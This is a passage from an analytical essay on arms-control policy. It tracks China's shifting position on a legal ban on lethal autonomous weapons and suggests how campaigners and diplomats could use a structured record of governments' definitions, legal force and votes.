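| Legal force | 2016: a protocol. 2018: a protocol in its speech, but not in its paper. 2022: a "legal instrument". 2025: a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". November 2026: reported "support or willingness" for a protocol | When conditions will be mature, and whether China supports a protocol or would merely accept one |
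| Conduct | Abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2025; not among the five votes against in October 2026 | How it voted in 2024 and 2026, and whether it has ever changed a weapons programme because of its position |

A newspaper headline based on this record might read "China supports a legal ban on a class of autonomous weapons that includes none of those tested". This is longer than "China supports a ban" but still short enough for a headline.

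Campaigners can reasonably object that a long list of supporters puts pressure on hesitant governments, and that having to answer five questions may deter some governments from joining. Small foreign ministries may also lack the staff to reply. The campaign could still publish a simple total if it counted only governments whose definition covers at least one weapon that exists or is in development, and listed the others separately. The total would be smaller, but opponents couldn't discredit it by pointing to China's entry.

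Diplomats can also use the record to ask specific questions. At the GGE's first session in 2027, a delegate could ask China whether its proposed ban includes production, and whether it would accept a ban on a weapon with only four of the five characteristics. The same five entries would work for the agreement on military AI that Xi and Trump reportedly reached in Shenzhen, though neither government has published agreed wording to put under "definition" or "legal force".
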